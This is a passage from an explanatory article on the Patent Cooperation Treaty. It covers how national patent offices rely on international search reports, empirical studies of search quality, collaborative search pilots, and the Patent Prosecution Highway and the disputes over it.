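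The study's averages for inventions outside the PCT add to this doubt. For these inventions, which had no international report, the American office searched 1.8 classes, cited 7.0 documents and sent 2.4 letters. For PCT inventions, nine-tenths of which came with another office's report, it searched 1.7 classes, cited 6.8 documents and sent 2.6 letters. This suggests that part of the gap in the table comes from something unusual about the cases that American examiners had searched themselves. It does not prove that the reports saved no work, because the two groups contain different inventions.

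The data are also old. Examiners now have better translation tools and easier access to each other's files, so they may reuse more than they did for applications from 2003 and 2006. On the other hand, the study covers three large offices that could all do without the report.

The reports did not bring the offices' decisions closer together. All three offices reached the same result, grant or no grant, for 52% of the PCT inventions and 54% of the others. These figures count withdrawn applications as not granted, so they don't measure disagreement among examiners exactly, but the economists had already excluded the fields where the laws differ most. The offices seem to have used one another's documents while still judging for themselves, much as the treaty's drafters intended.

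### Applications that never arrive

A report can save a national office the most work when the applicant reads it and gives up. If the patch company had read its discouraging report and decided not to pay for translations and foreign lawyers, no national examiner would have opened the file. Petit and colleagues could not observe this effect because they studied only inventions that had reached all three offices.

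Okada measured this reuse using a change of policy in Japan. In the late 1990s, the Japanese office prioritized speed and aimed to reply to every request for examination within 12 months. During 1999, it shifted its emphasis to search quality. The change was useful for research because it received little publicity, so applicants had no chance to adapt their applications in advance. Okada compared international applications filed in Japanese before and after the change, between April 1998 and March 2001.

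After August 1999, the number of X and Y documents in the average search report rose by nearly 10%. Reports also listed more foreign patents without a Japanese version and more scientific literature, both of which take more effort to find. The share of applications entering the American national phase fell by about 4 percentage points, and the share entering the European one by about 6. These estimates control for field, year, number of claims and applicant.

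Comparing reports with many and few damaging documents would have hidden most of this effect, because valuable inventions attract more citations and their owners are also keener to patent them abroad. Okada's estimates from the policy change are more than ten times larger than those from that comparison.

The method has weaknesses. The office never announced a date for the change, so Okada inferred it from officials' articles in an examiners' magazine and from the jump in citations. The number of applications almost doubled over the period, and the new ones may have differed in ways that the adjustments missed. The number of X and Y documents is only a proxy for quality, since an examiner can add weak documents to a list. But padded lists would probably not explain why applicants abandoned more of their applications.

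Better reports also took more work. The number of Japanese examiners hardly changed, and they issued fewer first decisions and grants after 1999. Okada could not say whether the gain was worth it. The Japanese office did the extra searching, while American and European examiners got part of the benefit because they had fewer doubtful applications to deal with.

### Can a small office still decide for itself?

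All these measurements concern offices with thousands of examiners or long experience of searching, and many patent offices have neither. One small office told WIPO that in ten years it had finished work on less than 10% of the applications it had received, and that it particularly needed other offices' results on the same inventions. In a separate survey from about the same time, nearly half the offices that replied lacked access to all the minimum documentation, the literature that every searching authority must consult. Only about 3% could search the full text of patent applications online.

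Small offices have trouble doing their own searches because of both cost and staffing. Database charges could come to many hundreds of US dollars per application, not counting the examiner's time, and small offices had less power to negotiate the price. New examiners need experienced ones to train them, and once trained they may leave for better-paid work in private firms. These offices accept the whole report because otherwise there would often be no search.

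Smaller offices are legally as free as the largest to disagree with the opinion, but that freedom may not matter much if they have no time to use it. If an office grants a patent after every favourable opinion, the searching authority has in effect made the decision without knowing the country's law.

People who work on access to medicines are the most worried about national offices copying the searching authority's opinion. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) requires members to offer patents in all fields of technology, but leaves them room to decide how strictly to apply tests such as inventive step. A country can use that room against secondary patents, which cover such things as a new form or dose of an existing drug and can keep cheaper copies off the market after the original patent expires. Suppose a country's law protects a new salt of an old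 drug only if it is a real therapeutic advance, while the searching authority's examiners require only that the salt was hard to predict. A national office that copies their opinion will grant the patent despite the stricter law.

Authorities are supposed to use the treaty's definitions instead of their own, but some offices suspect that the authorities' reports partly follow national habits. WIPO also accepted that an opinion predicts a national result less reliably for inventive step than for novelty, because the tests for inventive step differ more. Inventive step is often the main question with a secondary drug patent.

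Excluded subject matter raises a related problem. The European examiner's report at least showed that nobody had searched claim 3 of the patch. But an authority that is willing to search methods of treatment will treat claim 3 like any other claim, and in 2010 it did not have to warn readers of its report that many countries forbid such patents. If country A's office had received a favourable opinion on claim 3 from such an authority, an overworked examiner could easily have granted a patent that the country's own law forbids. A competitor would then have had to notice the mistake and challenge the patent to remove it.

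Some countries have gone further than accepting reports and recognise foreign grants. Petit and colleagues list five that are not members of the European Patent Office but give effect to its patents: Cambodia, Georgia, Moldova, Morocco and Tunisia. The PCT did not require this, and these states chose to do it by separate agreement. Such choices are still subject to outside influence. One developing country's office told WIPO that the use of international reports is as much a political issue as a technical one, and WIPO agreed that pressure from other governments and lobby groups would be in the background.

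One reply is that a weak office would make worse decisions without a report. It could register every application unchecked, and a company could then get a secondary drug patent just by paying the fee. It could try to search with a few free databases. Or it could leave applications in a queue for years, while generic drug makers did not know whether it was safe to build a factory. WIPO suggested that countries unable to justify the cost of a full examining office should at least consider relying entirely on the reports, so that they did not register patents without any indication of validity.

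Small patent offices seem to have valued the shared opinions on patentability. Before 2004, only applicants who paid for preliminary examination received an opinion on whether their claims were new and inventive, and many paid mainly to get more time before proceeding in national offices. In 2002 the member states gave everyone 30 months, so fewer applicants had a reason to request examination. Offices with little capacity to examine applications relied heavily on the opinions and feared losing them. Mainly at their request, the member states arranged for every international application to come with a report on patentability. The request shows that small offices wanted the opinions, but not that their countries got better patents as a result. A health ministry might also have seen the matter differently from the patent office that made the request.

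The reply is much stronger for the search report than for the opinion. An X document helps a country with strict rules and does it no harm. If a searching authority finds an old article describing the new salt, the small office can refuse the patent with evidence that it could never have found by itself. The opinion, unlike the search report, includes a judgment about how large a step counts as inventive, so the critics' objection to it has some merit.

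A small office could accept the report's search without repeating it and use its few examiners to read the cited documents against its own law, above all for drugs. This takes far less work than a full search, but it requires someone who knows the field and the national rules. WIPO thought that reading other offices' reasoning would help examiners in countries with little case law learn to frame arguments suited to their own law. The examiners might equally pick up the other offices' standards.

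Some offices do not have even one such person for each field, and the report cannot make up for that. When an applicant changes the claims in the national phase, someone has to judge whether the new wording avoids the old objections. Most offices told WIPO that the opinion still helped them by showing what kind of change to expect. Some of the smallest said they sometimes could not tell whether an amendment was acceptable and had to ask another office to re-examine the application.

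## Why do patent offices doubt one another's reports?

Many national offices find the search reports useful but still search again. One reason is that some earlier applications are still secret when the authority searches, so even a competent search would miss them. National offices also complained about how the searching authorities did their work, and WIPO set out those complaints at length.

### What the national offices complained about

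The offices agreed that the treaty's definition of prior art was wide enough for their own laws, but they doubted that the authorities' searches met that standard.

They had noticed that most authorities mainly cite documents from their own office, and some seem to cite almost nothing else. Some authorities also cited very few scientific articles or other non-patent sources. In the migraine patch case, claim 2 looked obvious only because the examiner found a journal article about a hospital pump. A searcher who looked only at patents could have missed the article and sent country A a favourable opinion on that claim.

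Examiners also complained that some documents marked A, for background, would have been marked X under their own law. The written opinion usually gave little detail about A documents, so a national examiner could not tell whether the searcher had read the damaging passage and rejected it or had never noticed it. This helps explain why examiners do extra searching when a report lists only A documents.

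The reports also usually left out the search terms, so the offices could tell little about how the examiner had searched. The offices thought the searches and the detail of the opinions varied a good deal between authorities.

WIPO partly defended authorities that favor one country's documents. It said that examiners work best in their own language and with documents in a familiar format. An invention patented in Japan often has an American or European patent too, and many authorities list these equivalents to help foreign readers. In some technologies, most developments appear in the patents of a few countries. Even so, WIPO accepted that an overwhelming preference for one country's documents across all fields might mean that the search had been too narrow.

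WIPO also pointed out that a national office has the same weakness when it does its own search. If a Japanese authority is likely to miss German documents, a German examiner is likely to miss Japanese ones. The complaint supports adding a second search by another office, but it does not show that the second search is better than the first.

### Lateness in 2009 and in 2025

Lateness was easier to prove. In 2009, 26% of applications were published without a search report, a substantial improvement on earlier years. In the same year, nearly 15% of the reports from the optional preliminary examination arrived more than 30 months after the priority date, when the national phase had usually begun. The authorities were not always at fault, since some applicants paid late and some receiving offices sent paper files to another continent by surface mail.

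The position is now much better. According to WIPO's *PCT Yearly Review 2026* (2026), the authorities met the three-month deadline for 87.7% of the search reports it applied to in 2025. For reports with the nine-month deadline, the figure was 98.1%. The five largest authorities differ a good deal:

| Searching authority | Search reports issued in 2025 | Sent within the three-month limit | Applications published with their report |
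|---|---|---|---|
| European Patent Office | 81,819 | 73.6% | 97.1% |
| China | 69,143 | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| Japan | 46,320 | 100% | 100% |
| South Korea | 30,984 | 98.0% | 99.1% |
| United States | 20,480 | 74.3% | 87.9% |

Only about 2% of applications were published without a report in 2025, weighting each authority's share by the number of reports it issued. The European office can miss its deadline fairly often and still publish nearly everything with a report because the timetable leaves about two months of slack before month 18. Preliminary examination has also sped up, and authorities sent 93.7% of preliminary examination reports by month 28.

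The three-month figures leave out delays before the authority receives its copy of the application. The American office, as receiving office, passed on only 39.1% of copies within four weeks, which probably contributes to the late reports on American applications. Very small authorities have the worst figures. Egypt's office issued 34 reports in 2025, and only 20% of the applications it handled were published with a report.

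So lateness is now a minor reason for distrust at most authorities. It also seems to have little to do with reputation, because the European office is one of the least punctual but has the best reputation for its searches.

### A test of what the first search missed

Complaints and reputations are weak evidence of search quality. Wada (2016), in *Obstacles to prior art searching by the trilateral patent offices*, checked searches against what happened later. Wada, an economist at Gakushuin University in Tokyo, took 97,828 inventions with priority dates from 2002 to 2005. Each had one international application and reached the European, Japanese and American offices. The applications for each invention in different countries form what patent specialists call a family.

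For each family, Wada collected every patent that examiners had cited against the invention, whether in the international search report or later at any of the three offices. Different countries' versions of one patent counted once. Wada then checked which of these patents were in the search report. By this measure, a perfect search would have found them all.

In the migraine patch case, the European examiner's report listed two patent documents and two articles. Wada's method ignores articles, so if national examiners had gone on to cite three more patents, the report would have contained two of the five, or 40%. Across about 1.06 million actual pairs of an invention and a cited patent, the search report had already listed the patent in 39%.

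European reports did best, both in the simple averages and after adjustment for the field, the number of claims and similar factors. When Wada's statistical coefficients are roughly converted into probabilities, a patent cited against an American application that had not gone to the European office was about 11 percentage points less likely to appear in the report than one cited against a European application. For Japanese applications the gap was 2 or 3 points. American applications that went to the European office did about as well as European ones.

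That last result could arise because firms that pay more for a European search differ from the rest. Wada tried to correct for this by predicting each applicant's choice of office from its experience, measured by how many applications it had filed and how often later patents cited them. After the correction, the advantage of the European office disappeared for Japanese applicants but remained for American ones. The correction assumes that experience affects the result only through the choice of office. This is doubtful, because experienced firms may also write applications that are easier to search.

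The effect of distance was larger than the differences between offices. On European applications, searches were about 25 percentage points more likely to have found a patent first filed in Europe than one first filed in Japan. On Japanese applications, they were nearly 40 points more likely to have found a Japanese patent than an American one. On American applications, searches found American patents more often than Japanese ones, as expected, but found European patents even more often, possibly because more than half of the American applicants had chosen the European office.

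Wada's explanation is that examiners study and work in one country, follow its industry and read its language most easily. An examiner from a country strong in optics but weak in materials science will find a relevant optics patent before a relevant materials patent. Searchers also missed more patents when an application had many claims or covered several technical fields, and they found old and frequently cited patents more easily. They did well in organic chemistry, biotechnology and pharmaceuticals, perhaps because applicants in those fields search carefully before they file.

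Wada counts every later citation as something the authority missed, so the figure of 39% is not an ordinary success rate. Many of those citations have innocent explanations, such as that the claims changed, the cited patent was still secret at the time of the search, or the examiner preferred a familiar document. The data also lacked citations for failed American applications, where one would expect the most damaging documents.

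The measure can also overstate the quality of an authority's search, because the report's own citations count toward the total. If the European examiner had added five irrelevant background patents to the patch report, its score would have risen from two out of five to seven out of ten without any improvement in the search.

These faults matter less for the finding about distance, because padding or a change of claims should not make European searchers miss Japanese patents in particular. Some of the gap must come from Japanese examiners citing Japanese documents out of habit, but the gap is large and fits what the offices had told WIPO. Wada concludes that a second search duplicates the first only where the two offices can find the same literature. On that view, an office that accepts the international report and then searches documents in its own language is using its time well.

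### Why nobody can rank the authorities

In 2010, WIPO warned that it was unclear how the offices' impressions of one another's reports related to any objective measure of quality. People remember a report with a bad mistake better than the many without one. Checking a search properly takes a skilled examiner a lot of time, and the offices are short of skilled examiners. The offices also had not agreed on a method that would make one authority's checks comparable with another's. But WIPO thought the impressions mattered whether or not they were fair, because an office decides how much to rely on a report based on how good it believes the report is.

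WIPO later began to publish statistics on the reports. In a circular that came with its *Report on Characteristics of International Search Reports* (2012), it told the authorities that some comparisons between them would be meaningless and that each should look mainly at its own trends. One measure was the share of cited patents in languages other than the authority's own. English-speaking offices score very low because so many inventions have a version in English. The Nordic Patent Institute, whose official languages are Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian, scores high because its region has few patents in those languages and its examiners read others well, so the score doesn't prove that it searches more widely. WIPO doubted that the authorities could ever agree on a simple measure of quality.

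WIPO has prepared statistics on international search reports for more than ten years, according to its *Report on Characteristics of International Search Reports* (2026). Its *List of Characteristics of International Search Reports* (2026) includes the share of reports with at least one X, Y or E document, the average number of citations, and the countries that published the cited patents. An authority could learn from these statistics that it had started to cite fewer articles, but not whether it had overlooked a better one.

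The authorities had discussed a sharper test in 2012, which was to look for applications where the international report listed only A documents, the applicant changed nothing, and a national search then found an X or Y document. This would rule out most of the innocent explanations that complicate Wada's figures. It would still depend on the national examiner having judged the new document correctly, and someone would have to read the files to check that.

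### How an office becomes a searching authority, and who checks it

The treaty's member states, meeting as its assembly, appoint the authorities for fixed terms, with advice from a technical committee of the same states. For the latest round, each authority had to apply by 1 December 2025 with a form and a report on its quality management, the procedures it uses to check and correct its own work.

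UANIPIO's *The PCT Committee for Technical Cooperation recommended the extension of the appointment* (2026) describes what Ukraine's patent office submitted to the committee. The office listed examiners in the main technical fields with an average of about 18 years' experience, access to the required documents and commercial databases, and a quality system certified to an international standard. An office could hardly search well without these resources, but the committee would need a sample of finished searches to know how well the office uses them.

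The committee met on 2 and 3 February 2026, as WIPO's *Summary by the Chair* (2026) records. It recommended extending the appointments of all 25 authorities and, unanimously, appointing Mexico's office. The only recorded dissent was political. Ukraine dissociated itself from the extensions for the Russian office and the Eurasian Patent Office, a regional body, arguing that a state waging a war of aggression should not hold a position that requires so much institutional trust. Those two offices dissociated themselves from the extension for Ukraine's office.

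Between appointments, the authorities mostly check themselves and talk to one another. According to WIPO's *Summary by the Chair* (2025), from a meeting of the authorities that October, every authority reports each year on its quality system, and the others can read the reports. Some also take part in voluntary paired reviews, in which two authorities discuss each other's methods. Participants said the reviews increased their trust and led to practical help, and the meeting's quality group wanted more authorities to join.

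Internal checks can be extensive. The European office had reviewed 500,000 of its search reports and opinions by then, and it interviewed more than 8,000 users that year. Australia's office checks some work before it goes out, so that the examiner can correct it. But a national examiner abroad does not see the results of these checks for the particular report they are using, and none of the arrangements has an outside examiner redo a sample of an authority's searches.

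In July 2026 the assembly followed the committee's advice and extended all 25 appointments to 31 December 2037, according to WIPO's *PCT Assembly Approves Modernized International Search and Examination Framework for Users* (2026). New agreements with the authorities start in January 2028, and talks on renewing them cannot begin before July 2035.

With ten years of certainty, an authority can hire and train examiners without worrying about losing the work, and applicants know that the service will continue. WIPO also stresses that the authorities are now closer to their users, since Mexico's will be the third in Latin America and the Caribbean. But the decision doesn't help a national examiner judge which reports to trust. The assembly renewed both the authority that publishes all its applications with a report and the one that does so for only a fifth of them. Because every authority passed,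 official status does not distinguish a strong one from a weak one. Each national office has to form its own opinion, and the next scheduled review is most of a decade away.

### What applicants want from a search

Applicants might supply some of the missing discipline, because they pay for the search and many can choose who does it, so an authority with a poor reputation could lose business. Wada found that more than half of American applicants in the early 2000s chose the European office, despite its relatively high fees, while only about a tenth of Japanese applicants did. Among American applications that entered the national phase between 2020 and 2022, a large share still went to the European office. The American office issued 18.1% fewer search reports in 2025 than in 2024.

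But applicants and national offices do not want quite the same thing. A company about to spend heavily on patents in ten countries has good reason to want bad news early. Another may mainly want a favourable opinion to show investors, and would prefer that the examiner not find the pump article. Okada's evidence from Japan shows that applicants abandoned more applications after the searches improved, which suggests that they read the reports and act on them. It does not show which kind of report they would have chosen.

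Mondaq's undated *Survey Results for All the Countries Subject to the Survey* summarises answers from 52 firms and other organisations that handle applications in ten countries, including the United States, India and Brazil. Over about three years, 79% of them had used the European office. In choosing an office for the international search, they gave high priority to the cost of the international phase, whether the cited documents were apt, and how the citations would affect later examination. Among the costs, 75% named the search fee. Those who avoided the Japanese office most often said that they did no business in Japan. Many also said that they could not read the documents it cited, because so many existed only in Japanese, so even excellent searches may have been of little use to them.

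Applicants can address the language gap directly by requesting a supplementary search from a second authority, but few do. In 2025, authorities issued only 35 supplementary reports, 27 of them from the European office. Most applicants seem content to let the national offices find the remaining documents later, which avoids an extra fee in the international phase.

Patent offices also sometimes contract searches out to private firms, so the office named on a report may not have done the search. Wada mentions this but credits each report to the office that issued it, and WIPO's statistics do not list contracted searches separately. It is therefore unclear whether contracting explains any of the American office's weaker results in Wada's study.

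### Telling the searcher what was missed

A searching authority rarely learns what happened to its report. The European examiner in the patch case would not normally hear that country C's examiner had found nothing against claim 3, or that another office had found a better document than the 2021 application. The member states have tried two modest ways to get such information back to searching examiners, besides experiments in which several offices searched together.

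The British patent office began a feedback scheme in 2019, and at first it alone commented, on five reports from each participating authority. WIPO's *International Search Report Feedback Pilot* (2024) describes a larger round with the offices of Australia, Canada, Israel, Singapore and the United States. Each of the six offices commented on eight applications that had entered its national phase after another participant had searched them. Britain's office is not a searching authority, so it gave comments without receiving any. The 48 forms recorded, among other things, whether the national examiner had relied on documents missing from the report, disagreed with any X, Y or A category, or searched in new places.

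All the authorities found the new documents the most useful part of the forms, especially when the form explained how the examiner had found them. One authority used this information to spot gaps in its search strategy. Another passed the forms to the original examiners, who valued a second opinion. Some forms were of little use because they named a new document without giving the search terms, or did not say why the national examiner had preferred it.

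The participants agreed that eight applications per office were too few to show a pattern or justify new training. Some of the searches were also about ten years old, so the examiners could hardly remember them and might have changed their methods since. One authority worried that the new documents might be different but no better, an uncertainty that also affects Wada's figures. Several participants wanted to use applications still under examination. Everyone was willing to repeat the exercise, if not too often, but they had no definite plans, and a bigger scheme would take examiners away from examining.

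The other channel is open to the public. Since July 2012, anyone has been able to send WIPO documents, anonymously if they wish, that might show an invention in a published international application to be old or obvious. A rival maker of drug patches would have a clear motive to do so. WIPO's *Third Party Observations* (2026), a review prepared for the authorities' meeting in October 2026, counts 5,246 submissions up to the end of June on 4,991 applications, about 0.15% of those published in the period. The submissions cluster in chemistry and are almost absent in telecommunications. About a third of the cited documents were not patents, a much higher share than in ordinary search reports, so the public supplies some of what the national offices thought the searches lacked.

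The submissions usually come too late for the searcher, because WIPO accepts them only after publication, when the search report nearly always exists already. Just 0.7% arrived before the report. An examiner in the international phase is likely to see a submission only if the applicant has asked for preliminary examination. WIPO looked at 186 applications where a submission arrived before that examination ended. In 36% of them, the final report mentioned at least one of the submitted documents, though sometimes only to dismiss it. Examiners considered most of the documents less relevant than those already in the search report. In a few cases, a submitted document was the most relevant one, or the only relevant one.

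This is mildly reassuring about the searches, because people who wrote in, often with a commercial interest in defeating the patent, usually submitted nothing better than what the examiner had found. But the sample is small, and in the rare exceptions, a patent might otherwise have been granted wrongly.

National examiners may never see the submissions. WIPO sends them automatically to the 11 offices that have asked for them, and the others have to fetch them. The American office does not routinely fetch them and expects the applicant to disclose the relevant documents. Applicants replied to the submissions in only 133 cases during the international phase. WIPO calls the effect on national decisions the key issue but has not measured it, and has asked the authorities for any information they have.

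In October 2025, Brazil's patent office proposed letting people ask an authority to analyse a document they had submitted, starting with a trial among willing offices. One authority offered to join. Others objected that the analysis would add work and delay, that the rules gave no basis for charging a fee, and that an earlier deadline would exclude many submissions, since only about 40% arrive within 24 months of the priority date. Some feared that the person submitting the document might become a party to the case. The meeting asked Brazil to revise the proposal, and its office was still studying the comments in August 2026.

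## What happened when patent offices tried to share more of the work?

Feedback forms and letters from competitors reach a searching examiner only after the report has gone out, if at all. Companies had asked for something more ambitious, a single search report with the views of examiners from all the major offices, to help them decide where to seek patents. In June 2010 the PCT's working group, where member states prepare changes to the system, endorsed trials in which examiners with complementary skills would write a report together.

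### Examiners from several offices, one report

The American, European and South Korean offices had already started a small pilot that May to find out whether examiners on three continents could work together on one application. The offices concluded that the examiners could, and that the reports improved.

A larger pilot ran from October 2011 to September 2012. The European Patent Office's *Evaluation Report on the Collaborative Search and Examination (CS&E) Second Pilot Project* (2013) describes its design. Each office supplied eight examiners, and each examiner was to lead on eight applications and help with 16 led by colleagues abroad. The examiners completed 137 of the planned total of 192 applications.

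The lead examiner searched as usual and sent a draft report and opinion, with a record of the search strategy, to one examiner in each of the other two offices. These two colleagues had a week to comment, add documents or search further. The final report listed every document that any of the three had found. The opinion included the colleagues' arguments where they added to the lead examiner's. Where national practices differed too much, as with methods of treatment, the opinion set out the different views with a standard explanation. In the migraine patch case, an American colleague might have added something on claim 3, which the European examiner did not search.

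Lead examiners at both the European and Korean offices judged that the comments had improved 92% of their reports, and the Europeans saw a significant improvement in more than a third. The Europeans added documents to 87% of their reports and changed the opinion in 27%, while the Koreans added documents to 71% and changed the opinion in 46%. The examiners had just worked on the reports, so their judgments are probably too favorable. The added documents are firmer evidence, though an examiner might sometimes include a colleague's document out of courtesy.

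The offices also asked examiners who had helped with a report whether they would rely on it when the application entered their own national phase. European examiners would have trusted both the search and the opinion in 70% of cases, and Korean examiners would have trusted the results in 84%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the Korean one includes the 55% of cases in which the examiner would still have wanted a little time for an extra search. The Europeans expected to search again in only 2% of cases, and their remaining doubts came from differences in patent law.

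The European answer is close to what the treaty's drafters intended, which was a single search followed by each office applying its own law. But these examiners had contributed to the reports, and a national examiner who had never met the others might have been less trusting.

Working together also took longer. European lead examiners needed 15% to 25% more time than usual for most applications, and the European office estimated the total time for a joint report at about 150% of what it would spend alone. Examiners recover the extra time only if they save at least as much later, so the applicant has to pursue the application at the other participating offices. The European office assumed that applicants who chose a joint report would usually do so. It also acknowledged that early comments from the Korean and American offices on possible savings were somewhat contradictory, and the American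 office had not finished its evaluation.

Some of the problems were organisational. A group of three could go no faster than its slowest member, and some examiners had heavy workloads or little incentive to spend time on the pilot. Groups worked much better once the members knew what to expect of one another. The reports also came late because the offices used applications that WIPO had already published, which they could share without asking the applicants for permission.

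In the third pilot, applicants volunteered their applications, which removed that obstacle. China's and Japan's offices joined the other three, so one examiner led and four commented. The lead examiner's final report did not explain any disagreements, but WIPO put the other four contributions online after publishing the report, according to WIPO's *Collaborative Search and Examination (CS&E)*. An examiner in Tokyo could therefore read the Japanese colleague's comments.

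The five offices accepted 468 applications between July 2018 and June 2020. The European Patent Office's *IP5 PCT Collaborative Search and Examination* (2022) compares the lead examiners' drafts with the finished reports:

- 70% of the finished reports contained new citations, and 53% contained new X, Y or E documents.
- The average number of citations rose from 6.1 to 8.1.
- In the drafts, 12.8% listed only A documents. The share was about four points lower in the finished reports.

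The European office warned that more citations do not necessarily make a better report. Still, the X, Y and E documents matter more than the total number of citations, and in some cases where the draft listed only A documents, the other searchers found documents more damaging to the application.

In a 2021 survey of participants, 88% called the joint reports beneficial or highly beneficial, but they had paid nothing extra for them. When asked whether they would pay the combined search fees of all five offices, twice as many said they probably would not as said they would. That price was very high and might well have exceeded the cost of the work, since three offices in the previous pilot had together needed only about 50% more time than one. The answers don't show how many applicants would have paid a lower fee, for example twice the normal one.

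The heads of the five offices adopted a final report in June 2023, as the Japan Patent Office notes, but they did not make the service permanent. The offices had not agreed on a fee and faced operational hurdles. A year earlier they were still considering several ways to set the fee, and examiners had needed manual workarounds to handle files and share their comments. The evaluation also took two years longer than planned because most applications had not reached a final decision in the national phase.

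Joint searching continued on a smaller scale. According to WIPO, Saudi Arabia told the working group in 2021 that its patent office was about to start a programme with Korea's.

### The Patent Prosecution Highway

The Patent Prosecution Highway requires much less cooperation between examiners. If one office finds an applicant's claims allowable, the applicant can ask another office to examine the corresponding claims early. The Japanese and American offices started it in 2006. A common version, the Global PPH, began in 2014 and now has 28 member offices. Many other offices have bilateral agreements.

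At first, the Patent Prosecution Highway accepted only binding decisions by national offices, and applicants could use a decision from the office where they had filed first at the other offices, but not the reverse. The offices gradually loosened both conditions. In January 2010 the American, European and Japanese offices began to accept favourable opinions from the PCT's international phase. In July 2011 eight offices began testing a version in which the order of filing no longer mattered, although this raised fears that applicants would seek out the most lenient office. *The Patent Prosecution Highway at the USPTO*, a presentation by Eloshway, a lawyer at the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), describes these changes.

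The company with the migraine patch could not have used the highway because its written opinion was discouraging. If it had paid for preliminary examination, limited claim 2 to an unusual valve and received a favourable report, it could have entered country B with that claim alone and asked for early examination. Claims at the later office may be narrower than the approved ones but not broader, and the applicant can't add a new kind of claim. The company would have had to leave out claim 3, the treatment method, which was the only claim that succeeded in country C.

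Applicants made 31,405 requests worldwide in 2024, according to the USPTO's *Patent Prosecution Highway* (2025). The five largest offices had done the earlier examination in 93% of them. The total is small compared with the about 645,100 national phase entries that year, even though it includes some requests that did not involve the PCT. The American office receives the most requests, but they make up less than 2% of its filings.

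The American figures for 2024 look impressive:

| | Highway applications | Other applications |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed in the office's first letter | 32.6% | 14.2% |
| Allowed in the end | 75.1% | 61.9% |
| Letters per completed case | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Average wait for the first letter | 7.7 months | 20.8 months |
| Average time to a final outcome | 15.3 months | 30.1 months |

Most of the time saved came from skipping the queue. Highway applicants got a final outcome nearly 15 months sooner, and they had already gained 13 of those months when the first letter arrived. The number of letters examiners wrote per case, the closest measure of work in the table, was only slightly lower.

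Highway applications also differ from others at the start. By definition, another office has already approved their claims, and the applicant has usually narrowed the claims to get that approval. IPWatchdog (2019) pointed out this self-selection problem in figures that showed 1.5 letters per patent on the highway and 1.7 overall. Some highway applications would have gone smoothly without any agreement between offices, but it is hard to say how many.

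Examiners also kept doing their own searches on highway applications. Around 2012 the American office looked at 155 highway applications that it had allowed in its first letter, the easiest cases. Its examiners had recorded a new search in 98% of them and cited additional documents in 94%. So the other office's work gave them a starting point and probably improved the claims, but it rarely replaced the search. Quality does not seem to have suffered from the speed, since Eloshway reports a slightly lower error rate than usual in allowances among all the highway cases in the office's random annual review.

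When a patent office examines one application early, others wait longer unless the office saves enough work to make up for it. As the wait for ordinary American applications grew from under 15 months in 2020 to over 22, the USPTO decided to make Patent Prosecution Highway applications wait about half as long as others in the same technology, according to its *Patent Prosecution Highway docketing update*. *Slowdown on Patent Prosecution Highway (PPH), But Still Twice As Fast* (2026), by the law firm Miller Johnson, estimated that the average wait for highway applications would rise from 7.5 months to 11.

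Six countries have gone further by agreement with the United States. Under the Accelerated Patent Grant programme, the owner of an American patent can ask the patent offices of Cambodia, the Dominican Republic, El Salvador, Mexico, Panama or Trinidad and Tobago to grant a matching patent based on the American one. National law still applies, for example on what can be patented. This is quite close to mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's decision as its own. All six countries have much smaller patent offices than the United States.

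### The proposal to write the highway into the treaty

Each agreement has its own conditions, which is tiresome for applicants, and they get no benefit at an office that has signed none. In 2012 the United Kingdom and the United States proposed writing the highway into the PCT's regulations. National offices would have to examine an application early on request if an international opinion had found all its claims new, inventive and industrially applicable. An office could suspend the service when it had too much work, and a country whose law was incompatible could stay out.

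Developing countries had been wary of such changes for some time. *WIPO Pushes Members On Patent Treaty Compliance; US Wants PCT II* (New, 2009) reported their doubts about an earlier WIPO plan, at a time when the United States was calling for an entirely new PCT. In May 2013 the working group sent the highway proposal back for revision. *WIPO Members Debate Reduction Of PCT Fees; Send Back PPH Proposal* (Saez, 2013) reported that some countries were worried about national sovereignty and the quality of hurried examination.

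The proposal came back in June 2014, and WIPO's *Report* (2014) on the meeting records the arguments in detail. India raised the most fundamental objection. Patent law differs between countries, and the TRIPS agreement deliberately allows for that. India argued that a rule encouraging offices to reuse international work quickly would lead them to grant patents without further examination, so countries would lose that flexibility in practice even if their statutes stayed the same. India also said that its law required examiners to take applications in the order in which applicants had requested examination, and that clearing national backlogs was not among the treaty's stated aims.

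Brazil's main argument was that telling national offices which applications to examine first would require a diplomatic conference to amend the treaty itself. The member states can amend the regulations in an ordinary meeting of their assembly, but under Article 58 the regulations may cover only matters the treaty refers to them, administrative requirements, and details useful for implementing the treaty, and no article mentions the highway. Brazil also objected to the opt-out, because an office that declared its law incompatible would be accepting an obligation to change that law. It also pointed to Japanese statistics in which applicants from two offices accounted for 85% of requests based on a first office's national work.

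The African Group thought the plan premature because it assumed that all offices could examine equally well, according to *WIPO Rediscovers Consensus As Delegates Agree PCT Amendments* (Saez, 2014). Third World Network, a campaigning organisation, said that moving an applicant from hundredth in the queue to first would pressure examiners to hurry so as not to annoy the other applicants. It feared that people who had filed only in their home country would lose out.

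The supporters answered most of these objections. The United States pointed out that the treaty already lets an office examine an application early if the applicant asks, and that earlier reforms to the regulations had no specific basis in the treaty either. Korea, one of the most active users of the highway, said its examiners were free to reach their own decisions regardless of what the searching authority had said. Denmark argued that a later examiner could do no worse than the first, because the later examiner would have all the first one's citations. Switzerland supported the proposal even though its own law would have required it to stay out.

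The chair, an Australian official, claimed to be "bemused" that some delegations kept raising what the chair's summary called "harmonization by stealth". The chair said that examiners study international reports in any case, and that this was the purpose of the treaty. The meeting ended without consensus.

The supporters seem to be right about the law. Nothing in the text obliged anyone to grant a patent, and American examiners searched again in 98% of the easiest cases, which shows that a well-staffed office does not simply copy. India is worried about offices with fewer staff, though, and the American figures are weak evidence about those. WIPO's *Sharing Search and Examination Work Products* describes how Sri Lanka's office accepts the five largest offices' searches when it examines foreign applications. The office also encourages applicants to submit claims that one of those five has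 already approved, because this speeds up the grant. Sri Lanka chose this freely and may be right to, given its resources. But the wording of the patents it grants will follow other countries' standards quite closely, whatever its own law would have allowed.

Some of the opposition was to changing the treaty rather than to reusing other offices' work. Brazil's office later based its plan for clearing its backlog on other offices' searches, and by 2025 it had joined the Global PPH. It could leave either arrangement, or change the terms, without asking the PCT's members.

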